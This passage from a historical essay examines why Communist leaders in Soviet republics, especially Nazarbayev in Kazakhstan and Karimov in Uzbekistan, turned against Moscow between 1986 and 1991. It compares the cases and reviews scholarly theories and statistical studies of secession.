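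Wilson also gives the movement a larger role than Beniuk does, arguing that the officials had power but no ideology, and that they took their ideas and many of their laws from the nationalists. Kuzio similarly calls independence the joint work of two elites, the intellectuals who began the campaign and the officials who completed it. On this evidence, the movement did more than the officials to keep Ukraine out of the treaty, but less to win the referendum.

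Grove (1993), in *The Role of Ukraine's Communists in the Ukrainian Independence Movement*, questions whether the two groups were so separate. He argues that Ukraine's Communists had kept a national consciousness, and that their support for independence should have surprised nobody because the Soviet system had promised them self-determination and forbidden them to exercise it. This helps explain why Communist officials could use national rhetoric so readily, but not why they waited until August 1991 to support independence, or why Hurenko and Kravchuk, who had risen through the same party, took opposite sides for most of that year.

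The officials did well out of the settlement. Ukraine did not purge former party members, the army or the security services after the coup. According to Beniuk, the old establishment kept control of government, industry and the farms, and used it after independence to resist privatisation and legal reform.

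## Kazakhstan, 1986 to 1991: Nazarbayev and the leaders who wanted to keep the union

Kazakhstan declared sovereignty on 25 October 1990, after thirteen other republics, and was the last republic to declare independence, on 16 December 1991. Its leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, was still arguing for a union in autumn 1991, while Kravchuk was campaigning to take Ukraine out of it. But the first crowd to protest against Moscow's choice of a republic leader gathered in Kazakhstan, almost two years before Estonia declared sovereignty.

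### The outsider

Dinmukhamed Kunaev, a Kazakh and an ally of Brezhnev, had led the republic's party since 1964. On 16 December 1986, in a meeting that lasted 18 minutes, its Central Committee followed the Politburo's instructions and replaced him with Gennady Kolbin, a Russian. Kolbin ran the party in Ulyanovsk, on the Volga, and had earlier been Moscow's second secretary in Georgia, but he had never worked in Kazakhstan.

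Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that Kunaev had asked for an outsider to block Nazarbayev, then the republic's prime minister. Kunaev wrote that Gorbachev never consulted him and told him only that a good comrade would be sent. Qalam mentions another theory, in which Kunaev's leadership had refused to merge the Tengiz oilfield with Russia's Tyumen region, but nobody has proved it.

The next morning students began to gather on Alma-Ata's main square. Helsinki Watch's *Conflict in the Soviet Union* (1990), a report by an American human rights group, reconstructs the protest from interviews conducted in Kazakhstan in May 1990. Estimates of the crowd range from 10,000 to 30,000. The protest was peaceful at first, and the authorities did not know how to respond. In the evening a prosecutor threatened force, and during the night, troops from outside the republic joined the local police and military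 cadets. The official death toll was three, with hundreds injured, and courts later sentenced 99 people. Both Kazakh groups investigating the events suspected that more had died, but officials denied them access to the records.

Several participants said they objected to Kolbin because he came from another republic, not because he was Russian. By 1990 Kazakhs were trying to clear themselves of a charge of nationalism, so they had some reason to play down ethnic hostility. Others, particularly Russians, thought Kunaev's faction had organised the students. But a few officials could hardly have brought out so many people if the appointment had not offended them.

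In July 1987 the Soviet Central Committee blamed the riots on Kazakh nationalism, a verdict it withdrew in May 1990. Moscow changed its practice sooner and did not send another outsider to lead a republic. Väljas, Brazauskas and Nazarbayev were all natives of the republics they led. This limited Moscow's choice to people who already had a local following or could easily gain one. Kazakh officials had less reason to feel encouraged, because Moscow had taken 18 minutes to remove a man who had led the republic for 22 years, and the protesters had gone to prison without reversing the decision.

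Nazarbayev came out of the protests unusually well. Whatever he felt at the time, he had behaved acceptably to Moscow and could later present himself as a friend of the protesters. One witness told Helsinki Watch that Nazarbayev had stood on the platform and told the crowd to go home. A Kazakh lawyer recalled that demonstrators had named him as one of the leaders they wanted instead of Kolbin. In his memoirs, Nazarbayev describes his walk from Kolbin's office to the square as a turning point in his life and accuses the security services of provoking the violence.

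Kolbin left in June 1989. He was already due to return to Moscow, but riots in the western oil town of Novyy Uzen probably hastened his departure, according to Facts and Details' *Kazakhstan Becomes Independent*. Nazarbayev, a former steelworker, succeeded him on 22 June. When a strike spread to the Karaganda coalfield in July, he flew there with the Soviet coal minister. The miners eventually accepted a one-year moratorium on strikes, according to *Perestroika in Kazakhstan*.

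### What Nazarbayev wanted from Moscow

Nazarbayev set out his position at length in a June 1990 speech to the Kazakh party congress, which the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated. He defended Lenin, attacked the radicals who wanted to break up the Soviet party and insisted that Kazakhstan's Communists belonged to it. Unlike Brazauskas, he asked only for the Kazakh party to have more autonomy inside the Soviet party, including the right to decide on personnel and money.

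Nazarbayev was much less accommodating about the economy. Ministries in Moscow controlled 93 percent of Kazakhstan's industry, and he argued that a republic without control of its economy had no sovereignty. Each year the Soviet Union exported $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion worth of raw materials from Kazakhstan. The republic also gave 10 to 12 million tons of grain to national stocks, yet ranked ninth of the fifteen republics in food consumption and tenth in housing. Almost one in six of its people lived on less than 75 roubles a month, compared with 4 percent in the Baltic republics.

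He also had a plan for making the ministries unnecessary. He said they had power over factories only because they distributed materials and equipment. The republic's own supply agency would take over distribution until factories could trade directly with one another. Each factory would pay fixed taxes and keep the rest of its profit.

Nazarbayev wanted a federation to which Kazakhstan would delegate some of its powers, at its own discretion. He blamed Moscow for driving other republics towards secession by delaying their sovereignty. He had told the Soviet Congress in March 1990, during its debate on Gorbachev's presidency, that Kazakhstan's parliament had the right to declare the republic's land and minerals its own property. He added that this was not an ultimatum.

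### Why the declaration came late

Nazarbayev was already demanding sovereignty in June, so the declaration's October date cannot mean he opposed it. The Astana Times' *Republic Day Marks 35 Years Since Kazakhstan’s Declaration of Statehood* describes how a group of lawyers, deputies and other intellectuals, led by the legal scholar Salyk Zimanov, spent six months on the text. Communists held 342 of the 360 seats in parliament, so there was no strong opposition to hurry the group.

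The larger difficulty was that Kazakhs and Russians, the two main nationalities, wanted different things. In the 1989 census Kazakhs made up 39.7 percent of the population and Russians 37.8 percent. From mid-August 1990, nationalists from both groups demonstrated outside parliament to influence the wording of the sovereignty declaration, according to Country Studies. A group called Democratic Kazakhstan published a rival draft, and the debate was heated.

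The final text dealt with this partly by offering something to each side. The articles translated in e-history.kz's *CHORDS of "Parade of Sovereignties"* made reviving Kazakh culture and language one of the state's most important tasks, but defined the people of Kazakhstan as citizens of all nationalities. They also declared the republic's territory indivisible, and anyone who publicly incited a violation of it could face prosecution.

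Towards Moscow, the declaration was firmer than its late date might suggest. Kazakhstan belonged voluntarily to a "Union of Sovereign Republics", with relations based on treaties, and kept the right to leave. It could suspend Soviet acts that violated its rights. The economic articles appear in e-history.kz's *In 1990, the Supreme Soviet of the Republic adopted the Declaration*:

- Kazakh law was supreme except in matters the republic had voluntarily delegated to the union.
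- Land, minerals, water and other natural resources, along with the republic's whole economic and scientific capacity, were its exclusive property.
- Kazakhstan was entitled to a share of the Soviet diamond, gold and foreign currency reserves in proportion to its contribution.
- It could conduct its own foreign policy and decide on its own foreign trade.

Ukraine's Communists had voted for much the same claims in July. If Moscow had accepted all of them, the union would have had few powers beyond those the republics chose to give it. Nazarbayev could support this text and still call himself a defender of the union because he was defending a different union from the existing one.

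### Reasons to stay

Kazakhstan already kept all of its turnover tax, so it had little to gain from the quarrel over that tax. A Kazakh leader who wanted more money had to seek it from the profits of the factories and mines that Moscow ran.

The republic also consumed more than it produced. Nazarbayev told the congress that the gap had reached 7.2 billion roubles in 1985. As a rough comparison, the republic's entire budget revenue in 1990 was 15.2 billion, according to Keller. Low official prices for raw materials probably made Kazakhstan look more dependent than it would have been at world prices. But Nazarbayev used the figure to discredit his predecessors, and he had no reason to exaggerate Moscow's generosity.

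Kazakh officials told Helsinki Watch that the republic got back only 7 percent of what it produced. This is hard to reconcile with the republic keeping all its turnover tax. Seven percent was also the share of industry that Moscow did not control, so someone may have confused the two figures.

Nazarbayev seems to have known that a strict accounting could go badly for Kazakhstan. He warned the republics not to start counting who owed whom "like quarreling neighbors sharing a communal kitchen". Yeltsin was then doing this in Moscow, complaining that Russia subsidised everyone else.

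Kazakhstan relied on other republics for supplies, too. In 1985, 60 percent of its consumer goods came from outside the republic. Its mines and factories worked with Russian ones under the Soviet plan, and by 1990 deliveries between republics were breaking down. According to Country Studies, Nazarbayev supported the union largely because he thought the republics' economies were too intertwined to survive separation, and he regarded independence as economic suicide.

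The border gave Nazarbayev another reason to keep the union. Many of Kazakhstan's Russians lived in the north, next to Russia, and in 1990 a dispute surfaced over areas on the right bank of the Irtysh river where they were the majority. At the June congress Nazarbayev attacked a historian who had written that part of the republic had belonged to the Siberian Cossacks, and said that nobody could alter its territory without its consent. Within the Soviet Union the border was mostly an administrative matter, and Gorbachev also rejected changes to it, but an independent Kazakhstan would have to defend it alone. In late August 1991 Yeltsin's press secretary said that Russia reserved the right to raise border questions with republics that left the union.

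Nazarbayev gave good economic reasons in public for keeping the union. The border may have mattered to him more than he admitted, because he could not easily have given it as his main reason without suggesting that he doubted the loyalty of more than a third of the population.

### Oil, mines and factories

Nazarbayev supported the union while seeking control of Kazakhstan's resources, as in the dispute over Tengiz, an oilfield near the Caspian Sea. Some experts thought the area held more oil than Alaska's North Slope. Gorbachev negotiated with the American company Chevron to develop the field, and according to Country Studies he consulted Nazarbayev only when the talks were almost complete. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Chevron would get half of the output in return for its expertise and a minority of the capital. Communists and nationalists complained that the price was too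 low, but much of the dispute was over whether Moscow or Nazarbayev would control the deal and collect the Soviet share. In June 1991 Moscow gave up control of Kazakhstan's mineral resources at Nazarbayev's insistence.

By then the republic had its own laws on property, banks and prices, which its main Russian-language newspaper printed in January 1991, according to a collection of translations held by DTIC, a US defence archive. Kazakhstan took part in the war of laws, but more quietly than Russia or the Baltic republics. It was not among the seven republics that Orlov, the Soviet finance minister, accused in March of withholding payments.

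The largest transfer came after the August coup failed. On 31 August Nazarbayev issued a decree, *On the transfer of state-owned enterprises and organizations of Union subordination* (1991), that gave the republic authority over all Soviet enterprises in Kazakhstan and ownership of their property. His government had until 1 January to complete the takeover. Meanwhile, directors could not privatise their factories or reorganise them to escape Kazakh control. From January nobody could extract minerals in the republic, or on its part of the Caspian shelf, without a Kazakh licence.

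Unlike Fokin in Ukraine, Nazarbayev was willing to take over the unprofitable enterprises as well as the oil and metals industries. Moscow could no longer reliably supply any of them, and he had been saying for more than a year that sovereignty required control of the economy.

### A presidency at home

Nazarbayev was also building up his own office. In the spring of 1990 parliament made him its chairman. Soon afterwards it turned the post into a presidency, and the deputies elected him to it without a popular vote. He told the party congress that only a president could stand up to the ministries in Moscow. A law of November 1990 made the president head of the executive, gave him the right to form the government, and merged his staff with the government's. It also created the post of vice-president.

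Nazarbayev had also renewed the party. Local branches replaced 70 to 80 percent of their committee members before the 1990 congress, many in contested elections, and more than three quarters of the Kazakh Central Committee changed. He presented this as democratisation, and to some extent it was. For example, the first secretary in Karaganda lost his post because he could not get on with the miners. But the elections also removed many officials who owed their careers to Kunaev or Kolbin.

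According to the diplomat Alexander Dzasokhov's later account in *Perestroika in Kazakhstan*, Gorbachev asked him in the autumn of 1990 to go to Alma-Ata and persuade Nazarbayev to become Soviet vice-president. The post went instead to Gennady Yanaev, who became the nominal leader of the August coup. Ten years earlier, few republic leaders would have passed up the promotion. But by late 1990 Nazarbayev had his own parliament and government as president of Kazakhstan, and as Soviet vice-president he would have depended entirely on Gorbachev.

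### Defection, insurance or loyalty?

Nazarbayev's record is consistent with loyalty to the union in some respects. He urged the other leaders to sign the union treaty and was to be among the first to sign it himself. In the March referendum, about 94 percent of Kazakhstan's voters supported preserving the union. The republic had reworded the question to describe the union as one of equal sovereign states. Nazarbayev still supported the union after the coup, when leaving carried no obvious risk of punishment from Moscow. US Secretary of State James Baker visited him that September, partly because of his role as a mediator among the republics, according to the Los Angeles Times.

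In other respects Nazarbayev looks like a defector. By 1990 he had begun taking minerals, enterprises and the power to regulate them from the central government, and the looser union he wanted would have made it hard for Moscow to take them back.

The coup tested Nazarbayev's loyalties because he had to act before he knew who would win. According to Country Studies, he was ambivalent about Gorbachev's removal and did not condemn the plotters until the second day. Once it was clear that they were incompetent, he gave Gorbachev his full support. A loyal ally would probably have spoken sooner. Ukraine's and Uzbekistan's leaders took the coup's failure as a chance to leave the union within two weeks, and Nazarbayev would have done the same if he had been trying to get out. Instead, he went back to negotiating, and also took over the Soviet factories in case the negotiations failed.

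Nazarbayev's policy therefore seems best described as insurance. A strong presidency and control of the oil would be valuable whether or not the union survived, so he could build up both without choosing between the union and independence. He valued the union as a market, a source of supplies and a guarantee of the northern border, but wanted to escape the control of its ministries. Because he supported the union and opposed much of the central government, it is misleading to ask whether he was loyal to "Moscow".

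Nazarbayev's willingness to pay for the union would be better evidence of his commitment to it than his speeches. Kazakhstan's absence from Orlov's list of defaulters is only modest evidence of loyalty, since a republic that kept all its turnover tax had less to hand over. The treaty would have been a harder test, because it required him to give the centre fixed taxes every year from mines he had just gained, but it never took effect. Records of what he told Yeltsin and the other Central Asian leaders in private during the three days of the coup would also help. His memoirs are less useful, because the president of an independent state had good reason to make independence look like a long-standing aim.

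The union ended without Nazarbayev's agreement. After the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced their commonwealth on 8 December, he quickly called together the leaders of the five Central Asian republics. The meeting raised the prospect of a separate Turkic bloc, and Country Studies credits the meeting with persuading the three Slavic presidents to admit Kazakhstan as a founding member of the commonwealth. Kazakhstan declared independence on 16 December, four days after Russia ratified the end of the union. Its independence law, reproduced in Adilet's *On the State Independence of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, again made land and minerals the republic's exclusive property. On 21 December, leaders of eleven republics met in Alma-Ata to enlarge the commonwealth.

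### Karimov's Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan was the first Central Asian republic to declare sovereignty, on 20 June 1990, eight days after Russia and four months before Kazakhstan. Its parliament put Uzbek law above Soviet law and claimed control of foreign and domestic policy. Islam Karimov, an economist and former planning official, had become first secretary in June 1989, within days of Nazarbayev taking the same post in Kazakhstan, and parliament had elected him president in March 1990. The Uzbek popular movement Birlik ("Unity") could not force the leadership to act. Karimov's officials controlled parliament and the press.

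Karimov probably moved first partly because a declaration was much less likely to divide Uzbekistan than Kazakhstan. Uzbeks were about 70 percent of the republic's population and Russians only about 8 percent, and it had no border with Russia. Taxes do not explain the difference, since Uzbekistan also kept all its turnover tax by 1989. Uzbek officials also had a fresher grievance. During the 1980s Soviet investigators had prosecuted large numbers of them for reporting cotton harvests that did not exist, and Moscow had sent outsiders to fill many of the vacant posts. Officials who had lived through this could want protection from Moscow even if no popular movement demanded it.

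Karimov, like Nazarbayev, was ready to sign the union treaty in August 1991 and did not treat sovereignty as a step towards leaving the union. After the coup failed, his parliament declared independence within two weeks. Karimov had the same reason as Ukraine's Communists to avoid a union dominated by Yeltsin. Voters confirmed independence in a referendum on 29 December, the same day Karimov easily won a presidential election.

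The Uzbek case weakens any explanation that depends on public pressure. After Russia's declaration, a leader could claim sovereignty simply because it gave him more power.

### The leaders who stayed

Most of Central Asia's Communist leaders kept power after 1991, three of them for much longer than they had held it under Moscow.

| Republic | Party leader in mid-1990 | Later career |
|---|---|---|
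| Kazakhstan | Nursultan Nazarbayev | President until he resigned in 2019 |
| Uzbekistan | Islam Karimov | President until he died in 2016 |
| Turkmenistan | Saparmurat Niyazov | President until he died in 2006 |
| Tajikistan | Kakhar Makhkamov | Resigned after the August 1991 coup |
| Kyrgyzstan | Absamat Masaliev | Failed to win the presidency in October 1990 |

In Kyrgyzstan, parliament chose the physicist Askar Akaev as president instead of Masaliev. In Tajikistan, former first secretary Rahmon Nabiev won the presidency in November 1991, but his opponents forced him out the following year during a civil war.

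The three survivors had all become presidents before the Communist Party collapsed, so they did not need it to stay in office. They also faced no movement like Sąjūdis that could beat them in an election. Nazarbayev ran unopposed on 1 December 1991. His main rival after independence was the parliament that had made him president, which could still control economic policy and state finances. Vitaliy Voronov, a former deputy and presidential aide, told the Kazakh news outlet Vlast that these powers got in the way of a president who wanted to carry out reforms unchecked. Nazarbayev had removed this obstacle by 1995.

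## Why the leaders defected: the cases compared

Rüütel, Brazauskas, Yeltsin, Kravchuk and Nazarbayev had all made their careers in the Communist Party, and all helped take power away from Moscow between 1988 and 1991. They differed in when they acted and how far they broke with Moscow. Rüütel defied Gorbachev when no other republic leader would, and Nazarbayev was still defending the union when it ended. An explanation of why they defected should also account for these differences.

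### Six conditions

Six conditions made defection easier:

1. The leader held an office whose powers came from the law and not from the party.
2. His republic had revenue and assets that he could control.
3. He had supporters whom Moscow could not order to abandon him.
4. Moscow had become less able to dismiss or punish him.
5. Someone else had visibly defied Moscow and kept his post.
6. He stood to gain personally if the republic's institutions outlasted Moscow's.

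The table applies these conditions to each republic at the time of a decisive act: Lithuania when its party left the Soviet party, and the other four when they declared sovereignty.

| Condition | Estonia, November 1988 | Lithuania, December 1989 | Russia, June 1990 | Ukraine, July 1990 | Kazakhstan, October 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with legal powers | Partly: an old-style parliament and its Presidium | Not yet: Brazauskas's power came from his party post | Yes: chairman of an elected parliament | Yes: chairman of an elected parliament | Yes: president |
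| Revenue and assets | Few: Moscow ran most industry | Few: Moscow supplied the oil | Vast, but Moscow still controlled most of them | Large, but Moscow ran 96 percent of the economy | Large, but Moscow ran 93 percent of industry |
| Support Moscow could not withdraw | Yes: the Popular Front | Yes: voters and most of the party | Yes: a narrow majority of deputies | Partly: a divided parliament | Partly: friendly deputies but no mass movement |
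| Moscow less able to dismiss or punish | Nobody knew | Dismiss, yes; punish, no | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Example of unpunished defiance | None | Estonia | Five republics | Eight republics, including Russia | Thirteen republics |
| Personal stake | Weak | Strong: an election in two months | Strong: Gorbachev had shut Yeltsin out of the leadership | Weak until August 1991 | Mixed: power at home, but a need for the union |

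None of these leaders controlled much revenue when he acted. Even Yeltsin, whose republic produced most of the union's wealth, could not raise taxes in the summer of 1990. The declarations claimed money that Moscow was still collecting, so the prospect of revenue could attract a leader before he had any. Having revenue mattered once Moscow retaliated. Lithuania depended on Moscow for oil and agreed to a conditional pause after ten weeks of blockade. Moscow could not blockade Russia, which produced the oil and paid more than half of the union budget.

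Brazauskas had no strong state office when he broke with Moscow. Parliament gave him one within weeks, but he lost it in March 1990 because voters preferred Sąjūdis. Leaders who relied on support at home rather than from Moscow could still lose it to a rival.

Estonia's leaders had no example to follow and little personal reason to break with Gorbachev, who had just chosen Väljas. They acted under heavy public pressure and stopped short of claiming independence. Ukraine's officials had little to gain from the centre's collapse while it still protected them from Rukh. Kravchuk put off the union treaty for a year but kept Ukraine in the union. After the August coup left Yeltsin largely in control of the centre, Ukraine's Communists voted for independence. Nazarbayev had a strong office but no mass movement behind him, and he needed the union's markets and its protection of Kazakhstan's northern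 border. He took over assets while continuing to bargain.

Dinmukhamed Kunaev, whom Moscow removed as Kazakhstan's leader in 1986, had a following but almost nothing else on the list. At least 10,000 people protested his removal, but Moscow sent in troops and kept its own candidate in office. Two years later, it might have hesitated to use force. Viacheslav Mikhailov, who headed the Soviet party's department for ethnic relations, dated the change to the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan where a public campaign to join Armenia began in October 1987. He told the historian Alexander Puchenkov that nationalists in other republics learned from the conflict that the authorities hesitated to act once a rally had more than 10,000 people (Puchenkov 2020, *Ethnic Disintegration and the Dissolution of the USSR*).

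The table cannot show which condition mattered most, because it has more conditions than republics. All five republics declared sovereignty, so it also includes no leader who had the same chances but stayed loyal. The conditions affected one another too. A leader who kept his post after defying Moscow became an example to others, and each new example made Moscow look less able to punish anyone.

### Did nationalism force the leaders to act?

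One explanation is that popular movements gave Communist leaders a choice between following the public and losing office. In some republics, the movements were strong enough to frighten officials. An official looking for a popular cause in 1989 could easily have seen that nationalism was one. Beissinger compared thousands of Soviet protests and found that demonstrations with nationalist demands but no democratic ones were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic demands but no nationalist ones, and drew ten times as many people. Economic demands did even worse than democratic ones, although living standards were falling sharply.

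*Secessionism from the Bottom Up* (Giuliano 2006) describes how competitive elections could make a regional leader answer to local voters instead of to Moscow. If those voters wanted autonomy, he would have to pursue it to survive politically, whatever he believed.

If this is right, leaders should have turned against Moscow after the public did, and leaders who faced little public pressure should not have done so at all. The first prediction fits Estonia and Lithuania well, where officials adopted demands that the movements had already made popular. The second fails in Central Asia, where no leader faced a movement that could have removed him, yet Uzbekistan declared sovereignty before Ukraine did. It also fails in Russia, where 907 deputies voted for sovereignty without a mass campaign comparable to those in the Baltic republics.

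Pressure from below does much better at explaining early claims to independence. Beissinger writes that by the end of 1989 nationalist movements dominated politics in the three Baltic republics, Georgia and Armenia. The same five republics declared independence, or set a course for it, before the August coup, while the other ten waited until Moscow's power had collapsed. The match is close, but it is weaker evidence about why Communist leaders defected than it seems, because the movements partly replaced those leaders rather than converting them. In Lithuania, voters rejected Brazauskas's party, and Landsbergis, who had never belonged to the Communist Party, then led the parliament to independence.

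The pressure was also less widespread than Beissinger suggests when he writes that movements or their sympathisers came to power in 1990 almost everywhere outside Azerbaijan and Central Asia. In Ukraine the Democratic Bloc won only about a quarter of the seats. According to Giuliano, independent candidates won many seats in these elections only in Moldova, the Baltic republics, Armenia and parts of Ukraine.

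### Did ambitious officials use nationalism?

Puchenkov reverses cause and effect, arguing that republic party leaders, out of ambition, produced nationalist and separatist feeling and skilfully inflated it. M. N. Tolstoi, a former deputy in the Russian parliament, told him that "the First Secretary in each republic wanted full authority" and that nobody wanted to answer to Gorbachev.

Much of this testimony comes from people who worked for Gorbachev or Yeltsin in Moscow, and blaming the republics' leaders takes some of the blame off these witnesses. Gorbachev's adviser Anatolii Cherniaev, however, disagreed with this explanation. He thought Gorbachev's mistake was to underestimate national feeling, because he did not realise that Lithuanians would accept any sacrifice for independence. Career politicians could not have created a feeling that strong in two years.

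Ambition fits Karimov, who claimed more power without being forced to, and the Ukrainian officials who gave up their party to keep their posts in August 1991. It also fits Brazauskas, who told his party's congress that the party could not win the coming election while it belonged to Moscow. It fits Rüütel poorly, because he defended Estonia's declaration before a hostile Soviet parliament when backing down would have been safer.

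Even in Russia, Yeltsin's rivalry with Gorbachev is a less clear explanation than it seems. Hale (2004) points out in *The Makeup and Breakup of Ethnofederal States* that the first draft of a sovereignty declaration came from Vitaly Vorotnikov, Yeltsin's conservative predecessor as head of Russia's parliament. Vorotnikov told the deputies that Russia could thrive only if it had the real attributes of independence while staying in the union. Yeltsin had won the chairmanship too narrowly to force such a measure through. A sovereignty declaration would probably have passed in some form without him.

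Ambition explains why officials were ready to change sides, but not why a republic became the better place for a career. Soviet officials had always been ambitious, and in 1974 an ambitious Lithuanian took the train to Moscow and waited for the Politburo's approval. As late as July 1990, Volodymyr Ivashko gave up the chairmanship of Ukraine's parliament to become Gorbachev's deputy in the party, and Kravchuk took the post he had left. Both men were seeking advancement, but Ivashko misjudged where to find it.

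### Did the federation give them the tools?

The federal structure is an obvious possible explanation. Moscow had given each republic the outward institutions of a state and often favoured its main nationality for local jobs. Movements could therefore demand a sovereignty that already existed on paper, and officials could use the offices they held to deliver it. Beissinger describes the collapse of communism as largely the process of making such bogus sovereignties genuine.

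Beissinger also compares the Soviet Union with other communist states. The communist governments that fell between 1989 and 1991, except Albania's, either belonged to the Soviet bloc or ruled an ethnic federation. The six that survived, among them China, Vietnam and Cuba, had come to power independently of Moscow and did not divide their countries into ethnic republics. But none of the six had allowed political freedoms like Gorbachev's, and he considers this the main reason they survived. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of federalism from that of reform.

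The federal structure explains well the borders along which the Soviet Union split. Hale (1998) observes in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that both the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia split into their highest-ranking units. Tatarstan had more people than Estonia and a good deal of oil, but it was a rank lower and remained in Russia.

The institutional explanation does not explain when the break came. The republics had possessed most of these institutions for decades without using them against Moscow, because the party chose the people in charge. It also does not explain why Lithuania and Uzbekistan, which had the same rank and constitutional rights, behaved so differently in 1990. Russia fits the explanation poorly too, because it had fewer institutions of its own than any other republic, yet did the union the most damage once it had an elected parliament.

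The elections of 1989 and 1990 put the republics' offices beyond the party's control. After that, even an official with no sympathy for nationalism could gain from claiming more power for his parliament. This seems the best explanation of why all fifteen republics declared sovereignty, including the quiet ones, although Estonia and the four republics that followed it did so before they had elected new parliaments. Those five declarations depended more on popular pressure and, in Estonia's case, on a party leadership that believed Gorbachev would tolerate a declaration.

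### What the statistical studies found

Case histories can always be read selectively, and several researchers have looked for patterns across many more Soviet regions. In *The Parade of Sovereignties*, Hale (2000) tested rival theories of secession on 45 ethnically distinct regions, more than any earlier study of the Soviet Union. He compared how separatist the regions were by when they declared sovereignty. The most separatist tended to be the richest, the least assimilated and the ones that already had the most autonomy. The examples set by other regions, known as demonstration effects, also had a powerful influence.

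The finding on wealth goes against the idea that poor and neglected regions are the most likely to leave. *The USSR, Russian Federation, & South Africa* (Roh, 2009), a student paper that reviews the theories, quotes Hale's reasoning that a rich region has the most to lose if the central government exploits it, while a poor one that leaves risks losing subsidies, technology and better-paid jobs. The Baltic republics and Kazakhstan fit this quite well.

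Two of the theories Hale tested concern leaders. In one, officials turn separatist when the centre blocks their promotion. In the other, successful officials do so to protect themselves from younger rivals who are courting a discontented public. Hale found no support for the claim that a group's upward mobility was decisive. Yeltsin is a good example of the first motive and Brazauskas of the second, so both existed, but they do not predict which regions were the most separatist.

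He also found that neither past independence nor a history of severe exploitation explained the pattern. Two years earlier, in a 1998 policy memo, he had listed independence and violent treatment by Moscow among the main causes of secession, with the Baltic republics as his leading example of the first. The Baltic republics had been independent between the wars, but they were also rich and unassimilated, so their case alone cannot show which of these mattered. Memories of the 1940 annexation may still have mattered to Lithuanians, but across the whole country such memories do not distinguish the more separatist regions from the less separatist ones.

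*The Disposition to Secede* (Emizet and Hesli, 1995) used the dates of sovereignty declarations to measure how inclined a region was to secede. Giuliano reasonably criticises it for relying on this single indicator. The measure ranks Uzbekistan as more separatist than Armenia because it declared sovereignty two months earlier, even though by the spring of 1991 Armenia was planning a referendum on independence while Uzbekistan's leaders were negotiating to stay in the union. Kazakhstan's late date partly reflects six months of drafting and an argument over wording. An early declaration can show eagerness to leave, but it can also show that a leader controlled his parliament and had no large minority to worry about.

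Suesse (2014), in *Accounting for the Size of Nations*, avoids some of this problem by measuring what the public wanted separately from what leaders did. For the public, he used Beissinger's record of 5,584 demonstrations between December 1986 and December 1992. He selected the 1,880 that called for independence or far-reaching autonomy and assigned them to 184 provinces, 121 of which had at least one. For leaders, he used the number of separatist declarations that provinces inside Russia issued up to 1994, and the dates of sovereignty declarations by 128 units across the Soviet Union.

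The features of a province that predicted its protests often differed from those that predicted its leaders' declarations, which suggests that leaders were not simply passing on what their people wanted.

| Feature of the province | Protests | Leaders' declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Larger population | More, even per head | More, and earlier |
| Majority language further from Russian | More for autonomy | More likely to issue any, but little effect on how many |
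| Higher income | Somewhat more for autonomy | No clear effect, or fewer |
| Another country would surround it if it left | No clear effect | Fewer, and in some tests later |
| Direct subsidies from Moscow | Fewer for independence, no effect on autonomy | Earlier |

Leaders, unlike crowds, seemed to care whether their province would end up surrounded by another country. Shaimiev, for example, was cautious in Tatarstan, whose oil travelled through Russian pipelines. Suesse suggests that leaders may have understood the costs better, or may have profited from trade that a new border would disrupt. He also suggests that rulers cared more about the size of their future tax base than about cultural differences. That would fit the ambition theory, but a large province also had more bargaining power, which a purely patriotic leader would have used too.

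The result for subsidies helps explain why Central Asia was quiet. Suesse estimates that preventing one independence protest in a province would have cost Moscow about 250 roubles per inhabitant, roughly what it was already paying the Central Asian republics. The subsidies seem to have kept the public calm but not the leaders obedient, which Suesse finds puzzling. Perhaps leaders who received subsidies could safely claim sovereignty because nobody at home would push them on to independence.

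Hale found that rich regions were more separatist. Suesse used Hale's dates but many more units and a different measure of income, and found no clear link between income and early declarations, so the effect of wealth on leaders is uncertain. Suesse's 2014 paper is also a preliminary draft. The published version, *Adjusting the Size of Nations* (2019), covers 183 provinces and confirms that those more different from the centre had more separatist protests per head. The comparison with leaders comes from the draft and relies heavily on Russia's provinces, where leaders were bargaining with Yeltsin by the end.

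Giuliano studied fewer places in more detail, comparing the sixteen autonomous republics inside Russia. She read five years of at least two newspapers from each republic and collected between 40 and 100 articles on ethnic politics per republic. Support for nationalism varied widely. She argues that as the Soviet economy failed and competition for jobs increased, nationalists succeeded where they could persuade people that their own prospects depended on the political fate of their ethnic group. In her view, neither natural resources nor manipulation by leaders explains the variation.

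Some of her evidence is hard to explain with theories based on wealth. Khanty-Mansiisk and Yamal-Nenets, two ethnic districts in Siberia, produced 80 percent of Russia's oil and gas but made no separatist demands. Tuva, on the Mongolian border, was one of Russia's poorest republics and had a popular front with mass support. But the two districts also ranked below the republics in autonomy, which fits Hale's finding that existing autonomy encouraged separatism.

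Giuliano's method comes closest to showing leaders under pressure, but a leader could also exploit the appearance of pressure. She cites an account that Mikhail Nikolaev, the leader of Yakutia in Siberia, liked to tell Yeltsin's negotiators that a nationalist organisation was pushing him and that parliament had made some decisions against his will. This may have been true, but a skilful negotiator would have said the same thing either way, and Shaimiev used his own radicals in much the same way.

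None of these studies contains direct evidence of motive. A believer, an opportunist and a frightened official could all sign the same declaration on the same day, and they would look identical in the data. Suesse's comparison does make it unlikely that leaders were only carrying out their voters' wishes. To learn what else motivated them, a historian would need evidence from before the outcome was known, such as private letters or notes of conversations.

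### How one defection encouraged the next

The studies mostly treat each region as a separate case with its own wealth, language and rank. Beissinger argues that this approach misses much of what happened. He describes a "tide" of nationalism in which each successful act of defiance made the next more likely.

In his account this happened in several ways. People elsewhere saw that Moscow could be defied, and could easily apply the example to themselves because every republic had the same institutions and the same opponent. Movements that had succeeded helped others, partly to gain allies. Moscow also faced many revolts at once. It sent the same army and police units from one trouble spot to another until they were exhausted, and events moved so fast that each of Gorbachev's offers was out of date by the time he made it. Many of the officers who refused to use force against civilians in Moscow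 during the August coup had earlier served in operations against nationalists. Anisin (2022), in *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, found that lower-ranking members of the armed forces defected in 13 of the 15 republics, and commanders defected in three.

Kravchuk is Beissinger's main example of an official carried along by events in other republics. He had been Rukh's chief opponent in the party, and Beissinger argues that without those events he would have had no reason even to consider defecting. Beissinger dates Kravchuk's conversion to both sovereignty and independence to 1990. That is too early for independence, which Kravchuk backed only after the August 1991 coup.

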